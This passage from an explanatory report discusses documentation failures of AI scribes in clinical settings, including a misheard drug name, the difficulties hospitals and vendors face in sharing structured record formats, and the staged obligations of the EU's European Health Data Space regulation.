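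Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, found similar complaints in 162 Reddit discussions among self-described clinicians. Some felt confined by a scribe that could write only SOAP notes. Others lost the formatting when they copied a draft into Epic, and one wrote that scribes don't usually fill in the separate data fields that record systems require. These posts don't show how common the problems are.

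Misheard drug names are a particular risk for anyone who later extracts data from these notes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a Dutch-language cardiology clinic where a scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). Extraction software would probably miss the drug.

Scribes may also weaken the argument that free text preserves a doctor's reasoning. One Dutch practitioner said that summarising was part of thinking through a case and that the scribe could take this away. A draft based on the conversation lacks any reasoning the doctor doesn't say aloud. Some clinicians in Irvine now state examination findings and plans aloud so that the scribe includes them.

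Clinicians in Irvine also wanted the drafts to update the problem list. A scribe that, like MiADE, proposed codes for the doctor to confirm could fill some of the empty fields. It would need to interpret context better than MiADE does, because a conversation has no headings.

### Why common formats spread slowly

Hospitals that collect structured data still can't easily combine them, because each designs its own forms. Von Martial and colleagues published their form in a standard file format so that others could reuse it. But the file can't carry the functions that save doctors time, such as writing the paragraph for the discharge letter, so each hospital has to rebuild them. Even two hospitals that use the same vendor's software need the vendor's approval to exchange forms they designed themselves.

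The MiADE team ran into a similar problem. Epic and MiADE exchange messages in an established standard, but the hospital's local settings differed from the vendor's instructions, and these differences were often undocumented. The team spent a disproportionate amount of time working out how the record system read and wrote data.

Vendors may also have little reason to adopt a standard. The Augsburg software converts scanned forms into a FHIR-based format for nursing handovers that Germany introduced in December 2022. Werlitz and colleagues report that software makers are reluctant to support this format because it isn't mandatory, and they expect the old and new formats to coexist until the law requires the new one. An early adopter probably gains little, since few other institutions can receive the data.

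### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space, adopted in February 2025, requires healthcare providers to record six categories of data electronically: patient summaries, electronic prescriptions, records of dispensed drugs, medical images and their reports, test results, and discharge reports. Each entry must show who made it and when. Providers must issue the data in a common European exchange format, and they must accept and be able to read data they receive in this format. According to a Commission explanation from March 2025, reproduced in Ringholm's *European electronic health record exchange format*, hospitals often can't import one another's reports, even within the same country.

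The duties also apply to vendors, who may sell a record system only if it contains a standard component for exchanging data and another for logging access. Makers of medical devices and of high-risk AI systems who advertise that their products work with these components must prove it. The rules take effect in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to define the exchange format and set requirements for data quality |
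| 26 March 2029 | Duties for patient summaries, prescriptions and dispensed drugs, and most rules on reusing data, for example in research |
| 26 March 2031 | Duties for images, test results and discharge reports, and rules for record systems that hospitals build themselves |

The regulation doesn't require doctors to replace their notes with tick boxes. The exchange format must support both structured and unstructured data, and a patient summary may include text about the medical history alongside coded diagnoses. How much of a discharge report has to be coded will depend largely on the Commission's specifications. The six categories don't include nursing handover records, so the German format remains voluntary under European law unless Germany adds these records, as the regulation allows.
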